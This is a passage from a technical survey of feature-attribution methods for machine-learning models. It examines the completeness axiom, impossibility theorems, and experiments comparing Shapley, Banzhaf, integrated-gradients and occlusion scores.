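The proof requires $P$ to work for every smooth function. For a narrower class of models, other distributions may also work. In the earlier example with three voters, $t$ could be 0.211 or 0.789 with equal probability. Averaging the gradient over those two points on the diagonal gives complete scores for every multilinear function of three features. For a single function, one point can be enough. The gradient total is 1 for AND where all three features equal about 0.577, and for majority where they all equal about 0.211 or 0.789. But a user would have to know the function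 before choosing the point, because the point for AND gives majority a total of about 1.46 instead of 1.

The proof also assumes that every feature uses the same $P$. If each feature can have its own distribution, many more methods are complete. For example, with $f = x_1x_2$, the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,1)$, the path method that changes $x_1$ and then $x_2$ averages the derivative with respect to $x_1$ over the edge where $x_2 = 0$, and the derivative with respect to $x_2$ over the edge where $x_1 = 1$. The scores are 0 and 1, which sum to the output change of 1.

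## What completeness rules out: impossibility and trade-off theorems

Completeness requires a method that averages the gradient over a single distribution to average it along the segment from baseline to input, which rules out averaging over real data. Several theorems describe further conflicts between completeness and properties that a user might want. Some of these conflicts arise because a method gives each feature only one number, which incomplete methods also do.

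### Constant scores within a linear region

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its inputs fall into regions, and within each region the output is a linear function $w^{\top}x + b$, with fixed slopes $w$ and constant $b$. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) say a method has weak dependence on the input if its scores depend only on the region's slopes and constant, and so are the same at every point in the region. Gradients have this property because the gradient is $w$ throughout a region.

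Integrated gradients does not satisfy weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret show this using a baseline of $(0,0)$ and a function with slopes $(1,3)$ when both features are at most 1 and $(3,1)$ when both are above 1.

| Input | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

They find it counter-intuitive that the more important feature changes although all three inputs lie in the same region. But these scores are right as shares of the output. Moving both features from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the first feature's score and 3 to the second's, while each further unit adds 3 to the first and 1 to the second. The first feature therefore overtakes the second only when the input is far enough from the baseline.

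If completeness means that scores sum to the output change, it conflicts with weak dependence even for $f(x) = 3x$, just as it conflicts with linear agreement. Srinivas and Fleuret prove a stronger result because they use a weaker version of completeness, which requires only that some fixed formula recover the output change from the scores and the two inputs. The gradient of $3x$ satisfies this version, since multiplying 3 by the change in $x$ gives the output change.

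An attribution formula that uses only the gradients at the baseline and the input cannot always satisfy completeness when a function's linear pieces have different constant terms. For example, take $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$, with baseline 0 and input 3. Both functions have gradient 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so the formula gives them the same attribution. Completeness requires different attributions, because the first function's output rises by 2 and the second's by 1.

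The general proof works by counting parameters. A linear function of $D$ features has $D + 1$ parameters ($D$ slopes and a constant), which a method with weak dependence must compress into $D$ scores. Two different functions therefore receive the same scores, so no formula can recover the outputs of both from those scores. The proof relies on the unstated assumption that the scores vary continuously with the parameters. Without it, one score could store two numbers by interleaving their digits, and the scores would satisfy both definitions without explaining the function.

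The shortage of scores suggests the repair. For a ReLU network with constant terms, or biases, $b_1, \dots, b_F$, Srinivas and Fleuret show that

$$f(x; b) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_{k=1}^{F} b_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k}.$$

Full-gradients consist of the gradients and the bias terms. Both parts stay constant within a region, and together with the input they give the exact output. At $x = 3$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ gives $3 - 1 = 2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ gives $3 - 2 = 1$.

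The repair credits part of the output to parameters, but defenders of completeness want that credit to go to features. For the saturated function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$, the feature scores 0 and the leading constant 1 gets the whole output, whereas integrated gradients credits the feature with 1. Full-gradients also violate implementation invariance, because the bias scores depend on how the network is built. Writing the same function as $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ moves the credit to the constant inside the ReLU.

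### Predicting what happens when features are removed

Ancona and colleagues place completeness in a series of conditions they call sensitivity-$n$. A method satisfies sensitivity-$n$ if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features, the scores predict the drop in output when all the features in $S$ go to the baseline:

$$\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } S \text{ at the baseline}).$$

Occlusion-1 satisfies the condition for $n = 1$. When $n$ is the total number of features, the condition is completeness. A complete method must therefore correctly predict the result of one experiment, which replaces every feature at once.

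If the features interact, no list of scores can satisfy sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$. Sensitivity-1 requires each feature's score to equal the drop in output from removing that feature alone. Sensitivity-2 then requires the drop from removing any two features together to equal the sum of their separate drops. Three-input AND breaks this requirement because removing one feature lowers the output by 1, and removing two also lowers it by only 1. Three-input majority breaks it too, since removing one feature leaves the output unchanged but removing two lowers it by 1.

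Ancona and colleagues prove that all the methods they compare satisfy sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$ only when the model behaves linearly. Integrated gradients and Occlusion-1 also do so for nonlinear models in which each feature contributes to the output separately. For example, with $f = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and a baseline of zero, both methods give each feature a score of $x_i^2$, and these scores exactly predict the effect of removing any set of features.

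Real networks fall between these extremes, so Ancona and colleagues measured how closely the scores tracked the drops. For a range of values of $n$, they removed 100 random sets of $n$ features from each input and correlated the drops with the sums of the scores, averaging over 1,000 inputs per dataset. In every experiment, the correlation for Occlusion-1 fell steadily as the sets grew. They recommend Occlusion-1 for finding the few most important features, and integrated gradients or similar methods for joint effects. On a shallow network for film reviews, which was almost linear, all the methods did about equally well. Correlation does not depend on scale, so doubling every score would not have changed the results, and the test is weak evidence of whether totals are correct.

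A related measure, infidelity, does penalise errors of scale. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

$$E\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_i I_i\, \phi_i - \bigl(f(x) - f(x - I)\bigr)\Bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $I$ is a random change that the user subtracts from the input. The $\phi_i$ here are rates, so multiplying them by the changes gives predicted amounts of output. Yeh and colleagues show that several familiar methods minimise infidelity for different choices of $I$.

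| Change to the input | What minimises infidelity |
|---|---|
| All features go to the baseline together | Any complete scores |
| One feature moves by a vanishingly small amount | The gradient |
| One feature at a time goes to zero | Occlusion-1 |
| Random sets of features go to zero, with particular weights | The Shapley value |

Except for the gradient, these are the scores after multiplication by the change in each feature. The weights that produce the Shapley value are proportional to

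$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}$$

for a set of $k$ features. This is infinite when $k = d$, so the scores must predict the removal of all the features exactly, and only then do they minimise the error for smaller sets. Completeness enters as an infinite weight on one experiment.

The scores are different if all eight subsets of the three features are considered equally likely. Minimising the squared error then gives each feature 1/2 for AND and 3/8 for majority. The next table compares the predicted drops for one, two and three removed features.

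| Scores | AND | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Actual drop | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Shapley value or integrated gradients | 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 1/3, 2/3, 1 |
| Occlusion-1 | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Least error with all sets equally likely | 1/2, 1, 3/2 | 3/8, 3/4, 9/8 |

Every row of predictions contains errors, and dropping completeness only changes where they occur. If the prediction may also include a constant, the best scores under equal weighting are the Banzhaf values, 1/4 and 1/2. The constant for AND is then 1/2, so the formula predicts a drop of 1/2 even when no features are removed.

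Yeh and colleagues suggest choosing removals that suit the data. For photographs they remove square patches, because removing scattered pixels loses little information when their neighbours remain. The choice of removals has the same role as the distribution of interest in Leino and colleagues' measure, and requiring completeness would fix that choice in advance.

### Inferring behaviour from complete scores

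Users often rely on feature scores to predict how a model would behave if the input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that scores from complete and linear methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, can be no better for this purpose than random guessing.

They treat the guess as a statistical test. Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature slightly would raise the model's output, and answers "yes" with a probability that depends only on the scores. A user who ignores the scores and says "yes" with probability $p$ is right with probability $p$ when the output would rise and $1-p$ when it would not, and these add up to 1. According to the theorem, no test based on complete and linear scores can guarantee a higher total over a moderately rich class of models.

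Two one-feature models are enough to see why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare

$$f_A(x) = x, \qquad f_B(x) = \begin{cases} 1.5x & \text{if } x \le 0.8, \\ 2 - x & \text{if } x > 0.8. \end{cases}$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so a complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both. Raising the feature to 1.1 raises the first output to 1.1 and lowers the second to 0.9. Since the scores are identical, any test based on them returns "yes" equally often for both models.

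The proof extends this to many features by using models that are sums of one-feature functions. Linearity lets each part be scored separately, and completeness requires each part's score to equal its change in output. The model class is rich enough if its functions can vary freely near the input while their scores stay the same, a condition neural networks easily meet.

The same reasoning applies to spurious features, which a model should not use. If a feature's effect rises to 1 halfway between the baseline and the input and then returns to 0, its score is 0, the same score it would get if the model ignored it.

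Completeness and linearity share the responsibility. The proof needs each feature's score, in a sum of one-feature functions, to depend only on that feature's own function. Linearity in the sense of weighted sums doesn't guarantee this. For two features, consider

$$\phi_1 = f(x) - f(x') + (x_1 - x_1')\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}(x), \qquad \phi_2 = -(x_1 - x_1')\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}(x).$$

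These scores are complete, and the scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the individual models' scores. Users can also recover the slope with respect to the first feature from them, but this works by giving the second feature a score even when the model ignores it, which few users would want.

Dropping completeness for functions of several features isn't enough to avoid the theorem either. The proof uses completeness only for functions of a single feature, and every semivalue attributes the whole change in such a function's output to that feature. The Banzhaf value and Occlusion-1 therefore give the same score, 1, for both $f_A$ and $f_B$.

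The gradient can, because its scores are 1 and −1. But it doesn't show whether raising the feature by 0.5 would raise the output. A third model could agree with $f_A$ up to 1.1 and then fall steeply, and its gradient at the input would still be 1. Bilodeau and colleagues' result therefore shows that complete scores are poorly suited to some questions, but it doesn't show that any other score is suited to every question.

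As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question precisely and running the model repeatedly to answer it. To find the output at 1.1, the user can evaluate the model there. Questions about a whole range need more evaluations and a limit on how fast the output can change. If the output changes by at most 2 per unit of the feature, evaluations 0.05 apart determine it to within 0.05 everywhere between them. The number of evaluations grows quickly when several features vary together, since ten values for each of ten features make ten billion combinations.

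The theorem concerns the worst models in a class, and attribution might work better on trained networks. Even so, Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once the task is clearly defined, repeated evaluation can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. This supports evaluating the model directly when the question is narrow. Dividing an output change among features is a different task, and the conclusion does not count against using complete scores for it.

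### Errors in the model's outputs

The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and Occlusion-1 are all weighted sums of the model's outputs for different sets of known features. Those outputs may contain errors, for example because a method estimates them from random samples. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) calculates how much the weights can magnify such errors.

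The Euclidean norm of the change in the $d$ scores is at most the Euclidean norm of the errors in all $2^d$ outputs, multiplied by the following factors.

| Method | Complete? | Largest factor | With ten features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion-1 | No | $\sqrt{d+1}$ | 3.32 |
| Shapley value | Yes | $\sqrt{2/d}$ | 0.447 |
| Banzhaf value | No | $1/2^{d/2-1}$ | 0.0625 |

By this measure the Shapley value is about seven times as sensitive to error as the Banzhaf value, and completeness accounts for the difference. Suppose the output at the input is too high by $\varepsilon$ and the output at the baseline is too low by $\varepsilon$, so the errors have Euclidean norm $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$. The scores of a complete method must then sum to $2\varepsilon$ too much. The smallest such change adds $2\varepsilon/d$ to every score and has norm $2\varepsilon/\sqrt{d}$. The ratio of the two norms is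 $\sqrt{2/d}$, so no complete method can have a smaller factor, and the Shapley value attains it.

How much this matters depends on which outputs have errors. A user can usually compute the outputs at the input and the baseline exactly, and the argument above is then no longer convincing. Suppose that, with ten features, the other 1,022 outputs have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. The standard deviation of a single score is then 0.01 for Occlusion-1, about 0.0016 for the Shapley value and about 0.0006 for the Banzhaf value.

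The Banzhaf value still does better on these figures, but its errors can be smaller simply because its scores are much smaller. For an AND of ten features, each Banzhaf value is 1/512, or about 0.002, and each Shapley value is 1/10. The errors are then about 32% of a Banzhaf value and less than 2% of a Shapley value.

Lin and colleagues give a second bound that is the same for all three methods. If no output is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, no score can be wrong by more than $2\varepsilon$, because each score is an average of differences between two outputs. The whole list of scores then changes by at most $2\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$ in Euclidean norm, or about 0.063 for ten features and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. For the Banzhaf value, the factor in the table lowers this bound to 0.02, because 1,024 errors of 0.01 have a combined norm of 0.32.

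They also compare ways of removing features. Suppose two models agree to within 0.01 on all realistic inputs. If the method draws missing features conditionally on the known ones, the two models' outputs for every set of known features also agree to within 0.01. A fixed baseline or the marginal treatment doesn't guarantee this, because the method may run the models on unrealistic inputs where they differ. This comparison concerns the outputs that go into the average, so it applies equally to complete and incomplete scores.

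### Duplicated features and hidden interactions

Complete scores also depend on which features the user includes. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider a model with features $A$ and $B$ and a third feature $C$ that always equals $B$. Replacing $C$ with $B$ in the model doesn't change its output on real data. But with the conditional treatment of missing features, counting $C$ as a separate player changes the Shapley values of both $A$ and $B$.

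For example, suppose the output is $x_A x_B$, $A$ and $B$ are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and we want to explain the input at which every feature is 1. The amount to divide is $1 - 1/4 = 3/4$.

| Score | $A$ and $B$ only | $A$, $B$ and the copy $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3/8, 3/8 | 5/12, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Banzhaf value | 3/8, 3/8 | 7/16, 3/16, 3/16 |
| Occlusion-1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 0, 0 |

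Kumar and colleagues point out that this could affect a fairness audit. If $B$ is a sensitive attribute and $C$ is an innocuous one that matches it perfectly, the apparent importance of $B$ depends on whether the auditor lists $C$ as a feature.

Completeness causes only part of the problem. Under the Shapley value, $B$ and $C$ together score 1/3, less than the 3/8 that $B$ scored alone. The Banzhaf value keeps their total at 3/8, as 2-efficiency requires. No method that treats interchangeable features alike can satisfy both 2-efficiency and completeness. But $A$'s score rises under both values, so completeness isn't the cause of that change. Occlusion-1 keeps $A$'s score the same and gives both copies zero, because either one makes the other unnecessary.

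One proposed solution keeps completeness and gives up symmetry. If $B$ causes $C$, the method averages only over orders in which $B$ joins before $C$, so $C$, the copy, scores zero. Kumar and colleagues write that $A$ and $B$ then keep the scores they had without $C$, but this depends on how the orders are weighted. If the three orders that put $B$ before $C$ have equal weight, $A$ still receives 5/12 instead of 3/8, because it comes after $B$ in two of them. The scores stay the same only if the weights put $A$ before $B$ half the time.

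Kumar and colleagues advise against Shapley-based explanations except in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation. One reason for caution is that a sum of scores can hide how features work together. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give each feature one third for three-input AND and for the average $(x_1 + x_2 + x_3)/3$, but removing one feature lowers the AND output by 1 and the average by only 1/3.

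Any method that gives each feature a single score has this limitation. Three features form seven non-empty coalitions whose worths can all vary independently, so three scores cannot determine all seven worths. For example, the Banzhaf value distinguishes AND from the plain average, but it gives AND the same scores as $(x_1 + x_2 + x_3)/4$.

Completeness does, however, remove one sign that features interact. When features don't interact, every semivalue sums to the output change, so if Occlusion-1 scores sum to 3 while the output changes by 1, the user knows that the features interact. Shapley values would sum to 1 either way. A sum that matches the output change doesn't rule out interactions, since Banzhaf values, for example, always match it when features interact only in pairs.

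### Conflicts that do not involve completeness

Some impossibility theorems apply to both complete and incomplete methods. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings of strongly correlated features. When features are strongly correlated, models can predict equally well while relying on different ones. If one model relies mainly on the first of two near-identical features and another mainly on the second, a ranking that stays the same for both models must misrepresent one of them. The theorem states that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. "Complete" cannot refer to the axiom here, because a ranking has no amounts to add up.

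Fokkema and colleagues (2023) prove that no attribution method can in general be both robust and recourse sensitive. Robustness means a small change in the input never causes a large change in the scores. Recourse sensitivity means the scores point towards a change that would get the user the outcome they want.

Suppose an applicant succeeds if $|x| \ge 1$ and can change $x$ by at most 1. An applicant just above 0 can succeed only by raising $x$, so the score should be positive, and one just below 0 can succeed only by lowering it, so the score should be negative. A continuous score must then be zero at $x = 0$, so it gives no direction there, even though the applicant could succeed by moving either way.

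The argument does not involve adding up scores. Fokkema and colleagues' counterexamples include SHAP and integrated gradients, but also SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input and is not complete. They suggest that one way around the result is to allow a set of attributions for the same input. At $x = 0$, the set would contain a positive score and a negative one.

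## Experiments that compare complete and incomplete feature scores

Some people use feature scores to rank features, for example to find the five that matter most. Others use them to divide a change in the model's output among the features, for example to say that a driver's age added 200 dollars to a premium that rose by 500. Only the second use requires the scores to add up to the total change. Kwon and Zou (2022) point out in *WeightedSHAP* that multiplying every Shapley value by the same positive number breaks efficiency but leaves the order of the features unchanged.

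It is also possible to make any list of scores complete without changing the order. Take the model

$$f(x) = 0.3\,x_1 + x_2x_3x_4,$$

with every feature 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so that the output rises by 1.3. Occlusion-1, which resets one feature at a time, gives the scores 0.3, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 3.3. Subtracting 0.5 from each gives −0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 1.3. The order is the same, although the first feature now has a negative score for raising the output.

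Completeness is therefore compatible with every ranking. Most published tests use only the order of the scores, so they cannot provide evidence for or against the axiom, or measure the benefit of breaking down the output change. They do provide some evidence about how a method should weight marginal contributions. Completeness restricts those weights when a user also wants a semivalue, because the Shapley value is the only semivalue that satisfies completeness.

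### Shapley and Banzhaf values for decision trees

A decision tree sends an input through a series of tests on single features until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. In *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) asked whether Shapley and Banzhaf values rank the features of such models alike. Their four datasets covered Boston house prices, health (NHANES), health insurance and flight delays, and ranged from 506 to more than 1.5 million rows. On each dataset they trained a boosted model, which combines many trees of at most 4 to 10 levels, and a single tree with a depth setting of 10 to 100 levels.

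For each prediction, the researchers took the highest-scoring features under each value and counted the swaps needed to turn one order into the other. The table gives the average counts.

| Dataset | Boosted trees, top 3 | Boosted trees, top 10 | Single tree, top 3 | Single tree, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.02 | 1.05 | 0.08 | 1.73 |
| NHANES | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 4.33 |
| Health insurance | 0.02 | 0.73 | 1.10 | 6.79 |
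| Flight delays | 0.23 | 3.08 | 0.84 | 6.39 |

For boosted trees, the two values nearly always agree on the top three features, and on three of the datasets their top tens differ by about one swap or less. For the deepest single trees, they hardly agree on the top ten. Two random orders of the same ten features differ by about 7.1 swaps on average, but this is a rough baseline because the two top tens can contain different features.

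Karczmarz and colleagues conclude that the two values give essentially the same explanations, and they blame rounding errors in the Shapley calculation for the disagreement on deep trees. They have some evidence for the rounding errors. Two programs for computing Shapley values gave very different scores for the same prediction of the insurance tree. In an artificial tree where only one feature affects the output, the errors in the Shapley values grew exponentially with depth and swamped the results at about 50 levels, while the errors in the Banzhaf values stayed negligible. Such errors come from the algorithms rather than the definition of the Shapley value.

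However, exact Shapley and Banzhaf values can also rank features differently. In the model $0.3\,x_1 + x_2x_3x_4$, both give $x_1$ a value of 0.3, but the Shapley value of each other feature is 1/3, which puts $x_1$ last, while the Banzhaf value of each is 1/4, which puts $x_1$ first. They differ because the Shapley value gives each member of an AND of $k$ features $1/k$, while the Banzhaf value gives each $1/2^{k-1}$. A leaf of a decision tree is an AND of the tests on the path to it, so deeper trees can contain ANDs of more features. Disagreement between the exact values should therefore also grow with depth. The experiment can't separate this disagreement from rounding error, but repeating the calculation with exact arithmetic would.

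The agreement was closer when the researchers averaged each feature's absolute score over a dataset. For three of the four boosted models, the plots of these averages were indistinguishable. Karczmarz and colleagues prove that the averages are exactly equal in an idealised case, where the features are binary, all combinations are equally common, and raising a given feature never increases the output for some inputs while decreasing it for others. Each average is then half the average change in output from flipping that feature, however the method weights coalitions.

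Three-input AND and three-input majority both meet these conditions, and their average absolute scores are 1/8 and 1/4, half their Banzhaf values at the input $(1,1,1)$. The averages differ between the two functions even when the scores are Shapley values. But absolute scores don't sum to an output change, so ranking features by these averages gives up completeness.

The Banzhaf value was much faster to compute on large models. For the single tree on flight delays, it took 14 minutes, while every Shapley program took more than five hours. For the boosted model on the same data, it took 13 minutes, and the fastest Shapley program took 48. The times were almost the same on the small housing tree. Shapley weights depend on coalition size, so the program has to keep a separate running total for each size, whereas the Banzhaf program needs only one number.

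Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, cite earlier work for the claim that Shapley and Banzhaf values often rank features similarly, but do not retest it. Their method calculates how far a tree's Shapley values could move if a few more training examples of unknown class reached its leaves. It works equally well for Banzhaf values because both kinds of score are weighted sums of the leaf outputs.

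### Choosing weights to recover predictions

Kwon and Zou drop efficiency to find a better ranking of features. They start from a feature's average marginal contribution to coalitions of each size. The Shapley value is the plain average of these averages over all sizes, and they trace this equal weighting to the efficiency axiom. They object that some sizes may be more informative than others.

The experiments test a ranking by revealing the features one at a time, starting with the largest absolute score. At each step, they compare the model's expected output, given the features revealed so far, with its actual output. The recovery error is the sum of these gaps, and it is small for a good ranking.

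WeightedSHAP chooses its weights by trying 13 candidate sets and keeping the one with the lowest recovery error. The candidates include the Shapley weights, weights that count only a feature's effect when it is added first, and weights that count only its effect when it is added last. A user with a different aim can replace recovery error with another measure. On a fraud dataset, the search took only 0.18 seconds per prediction, after 20.7 seconds spent estimating the marginal contributions.

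One of the experimental settings can be worked out by hand. The model is $1.5x_1 + x_2$, and the features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. At the input $(-1, 2)$ the output is 0.5, and the average output is 0. Someone who knows only $x_1$ expects an output of −2.1 and is off by 2.6. Someone who knows only $x_2$ expects 3.8 and is off by 3.3, so by this measure $x_1$ should rank first.

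| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | −2.7 | 3.2 | 0.5 | $x_2$ |
| Effect when added last | −3.3 | 2.6 | −0.7 | $x_1$ |

The Shapley value picks the wrong feature here, and Kwon and Zou show that it does so over a larger range of inputs when the correlation is stronger. But with two features, the effect when added last is guaranteed to do best, because the score and the measure of success are the same calculation. The effect of adding $x_1$ last is the gap that remains when only $x_2$ is known.

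The recovery error depends only on the order of the scores' absolute values, so it doesn't measure whether they sum to the correct total. In the example, multiplying the incomplete scores by −5/7 gives about 2.36 and −1.86, which sum to the required 0.5. Every sign is now wrong, but the recovery error is unchanged.

With 100 equally correlated features and a linear model, the average recovery error was 1.65 for the Shapley value, 1.49 for a feature's effect when added last, and 0.77 for WeightedSHAP. The effect when added last was the hardest of the three to estimate, which is why Kwon and Zou prefer a weighted average to using it alone.

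The WeightedSHAP paper compared WeightedSHAP with the Shapley value on four regression and four classification datasets, using boosted trees. WeightedSHAP recovered the predictions with fewer features. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because WeightedSHAP selects the weights with the lowest recovery error from candidates that include the Shapley weights, so it could hardly do worse on that measure.

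WeightedSHAP's results on the true answers are more persuasive. On a dataset about aerofoils, predictions from its top ten features had a mean squared error of 0.53, and the Shapley ranking never achieved an error that low. On the fraud data, its top 14 features gave an AUC of 0.995, where 1 means perfect separation of the two classes, and the Shapley ranking never reached that. These results support choosing the weights to suit the task, but they don't show that a complete list of scores must rank features badly, since a user could add the same amount to every WeightedSHAP score to make the sum correct.

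### Selecting features

In feature selection, a developer looks for a small set of features that is enough to build a good model. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, argue that the Shapley axioms don't guarantee finding such a set and can even work against it. One of their examples has three features, and the worth of a set is the performance of a model that uses only the features in it.

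| Features in the model | Worth |
|---|---|
| None, or 1 alone | 0 |
| 2 alone, 3 alone, or 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or all three | 10 |

Feature 1 adds 0 to the empty set and 3 to each of the other sets, raising them from 7 to the maximum of 10. With the Shapley weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, its score is $1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 2$. The remaining 8 is split equally between features 2 and 3, which play the same role, so each gets 4. A developer who keeps the two highest-scoring features gets a model with a value of 7, although feature 1 with either of the others would give 10.

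The Banzhaf values are 2.25, 4.25 and 4.25, which lead to the same mistake, so efficiency is not the cause. With three features, the Shapley and Banzhaf values always produce the same ranking. For any two features, the gap between their scores is the average of two comparisons, one with the third feature absent and one with it present, and both methods weight these comparisons equally. The Shapley and Banzhaf values can therefore differ only by a constant added to every score, which is 0.25 in this example.

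Occlusion-1 gives the features scores of 3, 0 and 0, so it identifies the one that matters. But it would miss that feature if the data also included a copy of it.

Fryer and colleagues criticise efficiency for a different reason. Efficiency makes the scores divide up the worth of the full model, but a developer selecting features is looking for a smaller model. If extra features make the model worse, the scores add up to less than the best model is worth.

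Another of their examples shows that scores suited to dividing a total can mislead when used for selection. Three passengers live along one taxi route, and the fares to their homes are 3, 7 and 10. The Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6, because all three passengers split the first 3 equally, the two who travel further split the next 4, and the third pays the final 3. This is a very reasonable way to share a fare of 10. But a driver who wants to earn 10 needs only the third passenger, and the scores of 1 and 3 make it look as if the other two add something.

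In a simulation, the outcome $Y$ was the sum of three independent features plus noise, and a fourth feature $Z$ was the sum of the same three plus separate noise. $Z$ adds no information about $Y$ once the three original features are known. If the worth of a set is the share of the variance in $Y$ that it explains, the Shapley value is 0.26 for $Z$ and 0.16 for each original feature. Keeping only the three highest-scoring features would therefore retain $Z$ and discard one of the originals.

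The Banzhaf value also wrongly ranks $Z$ above the original features, with about 0.24 for $Z$ and 0.15 for each of the others. Removing one feature at a time gives the correct order, with 0 for $Z$ and 0.125 for each original feature. SAGE also ranks them correctly, scoring $Z$ at 1 and the others at 4. It keeps the Shapley averaging rule but uses a different worth function, a trained model's predictive performance. Changing the worth function therefore fixed the ranking here, while switching from the Shapley value to the Banzhaf value did not.

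### Ranking training examples

The same values can score training examples instead of features. The examples are then the players, and a set's worth is the accuracy of a model trained on it. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, use such scores to find bad data. They consider efficiency inessential, partly because accuracy isn't money and partly because someone who discards the worst examples needs only to know how the examples rank.

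Training is random, so two runs on the same examples produce different models with different accuracies, and the measured worth of each set is noisy. Wang and Jia tested the effect on CIFAR10, a collection of small labelled photographs. They scored 20 images, five of them with wrong labels, in five runs that differed only in the randomness of training. They then measured the rank correlation of the scores between runs.

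| Score | Complete? | Rank correlation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf value | No | 0.856 |
| Shapley value | Yes | 0.038 |
| Leave-one-out | No | 0.001 |

Leave-one-out applies Occlusion-1 to training examples by measuring how much accuracy falls when one example is missing. Like the Banzhaf value, it is not complete, but it gave the least stable ranking of the three, so dropping completeness is not what makes a ranking stable.

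The difference comes from how the methods weight the models they compare. With 20 examples, an example's Shapley value gives the model trained on the other 19 1/20 of the total weight on models trained without that example, so noise in that one model has a large effect. The Banzhaf value gives the same model a weight of 1/524,288. Leave-one-out puts all its weight on two models, one trained on all 20 examples and one trained on the other 19.

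Wang and Jia measure how robust a ranking is to noise with what they call the safety margin. Suppose one example is more useful than another by at least $\tau$ on average, at every set size. The safety margin is the least noise, measured over the worths of all the sets together, that could reverse the order of the two examples. They prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest margin of any semivalue. With 20 examples and noise measured by its Euclidean norm, their definition gives about $0.7\tau$ for leave-one-out, $9.2\tau$ for the Shapley value and $362\tau$ for the Banzhaf value.

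Adding a constant to every Banzhaf value to make the sum correct would not change the margin or the correlation of 0.856. Stable scores can still be inaccurate, since a method that always ranked the images alphabetically would be perfectly stable. Wang and Jia therefore also tested whether the scores were useful, and report that the Banzhaf value did better than the other semivalues at detecting wrong labels and weighting training examples.

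They also mention using such scores to pay people for their data. A ranking is not enough for this, because payments based on unadjusted Banzhaf values would fall short of a fixed budget or exceed it.

*Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) shows that Banzhaf values can be estimated accurately even though they have no known total to check the estimates against. The method evaluates the model on randomly chosen sets of features, each paired with the set of all the other features. It then fits a linear formula to the results, coding each feature as 1/2 if it is present and −1/2 if it is absent. If the fit included every possible set, the coefficients would be the exact Banzhaf values.

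They tested this on eight datasets with between 8 and 241 features. On census data with 14 features, they used 280 evaluations, whereas an exact calculation needs 16,384. The median error was about 2% of the size of the whole list of scores, compared with 11% for ordinary random sampling and 22% for the estimator that Wang and Jia had proposed. These tests compare ways of estimating the Banzhaf value, so they don't show whether that value is a better explanation than the Shapley value.

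### Keeping the total at low cost

Completeness doesn't necessarily require much computation either. *ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a complete score that needs $2n + 2$ evaluations for $n$ features. With 16 features, that is 34 evaluations instead of the 65,536 needed for exact Shapley values.

The method averages two marginal contributions for each feature, its effect when it is added first and its effect when it is added last:

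$$b_j = \frac{\bigl[v(\{j\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \bigl[v(N) - v(N \setminus \{j\})\bigr]}{2}.$$

These averages need not sum to the output change. The method divides the difference, positive or negative, equally among the features for which at least one of the two effects is non-zero. This is the same adjustment that can make any list of scores complete, except that it skips features that seem to do nothing. The result equals the Shapley value whenever features interact only in pairs.

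Hiraki and colleagues compared ESENSC with exact Shapley values on housing and credit data, using neural networks, boosted trees and, for the credit data, random forests. ESENSC's scores were close to the Shapley values in size and order, and generally closer than those of the usual approximations. In the housing tests, up to half of the features were random noise added by the researchers, which probably made agreement easier. The credit tests used only real features, up to 16 at a time, and the rank correlation was still close to 1.

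These tests do depend on the size of the scores, but they use the Shapley value as the correct answer. They can show that ESENSC is a good substitute for the Shapley value, but they can't show that users should want scores that add up.

The study also includes complete scores that did badly. Proportional rules divide the output change among features in proportion to their separate effects. Suppose those effects are 10 and −9 and the output rises by 15. The effects sum to 1, so the rule multiplies both by 15 and gives scores of 150 and −135. These scores sum to 15, as completeness requires, but they are useless. In the experiments, the proportional rules were unstable and gave scores far from the Shapley values.

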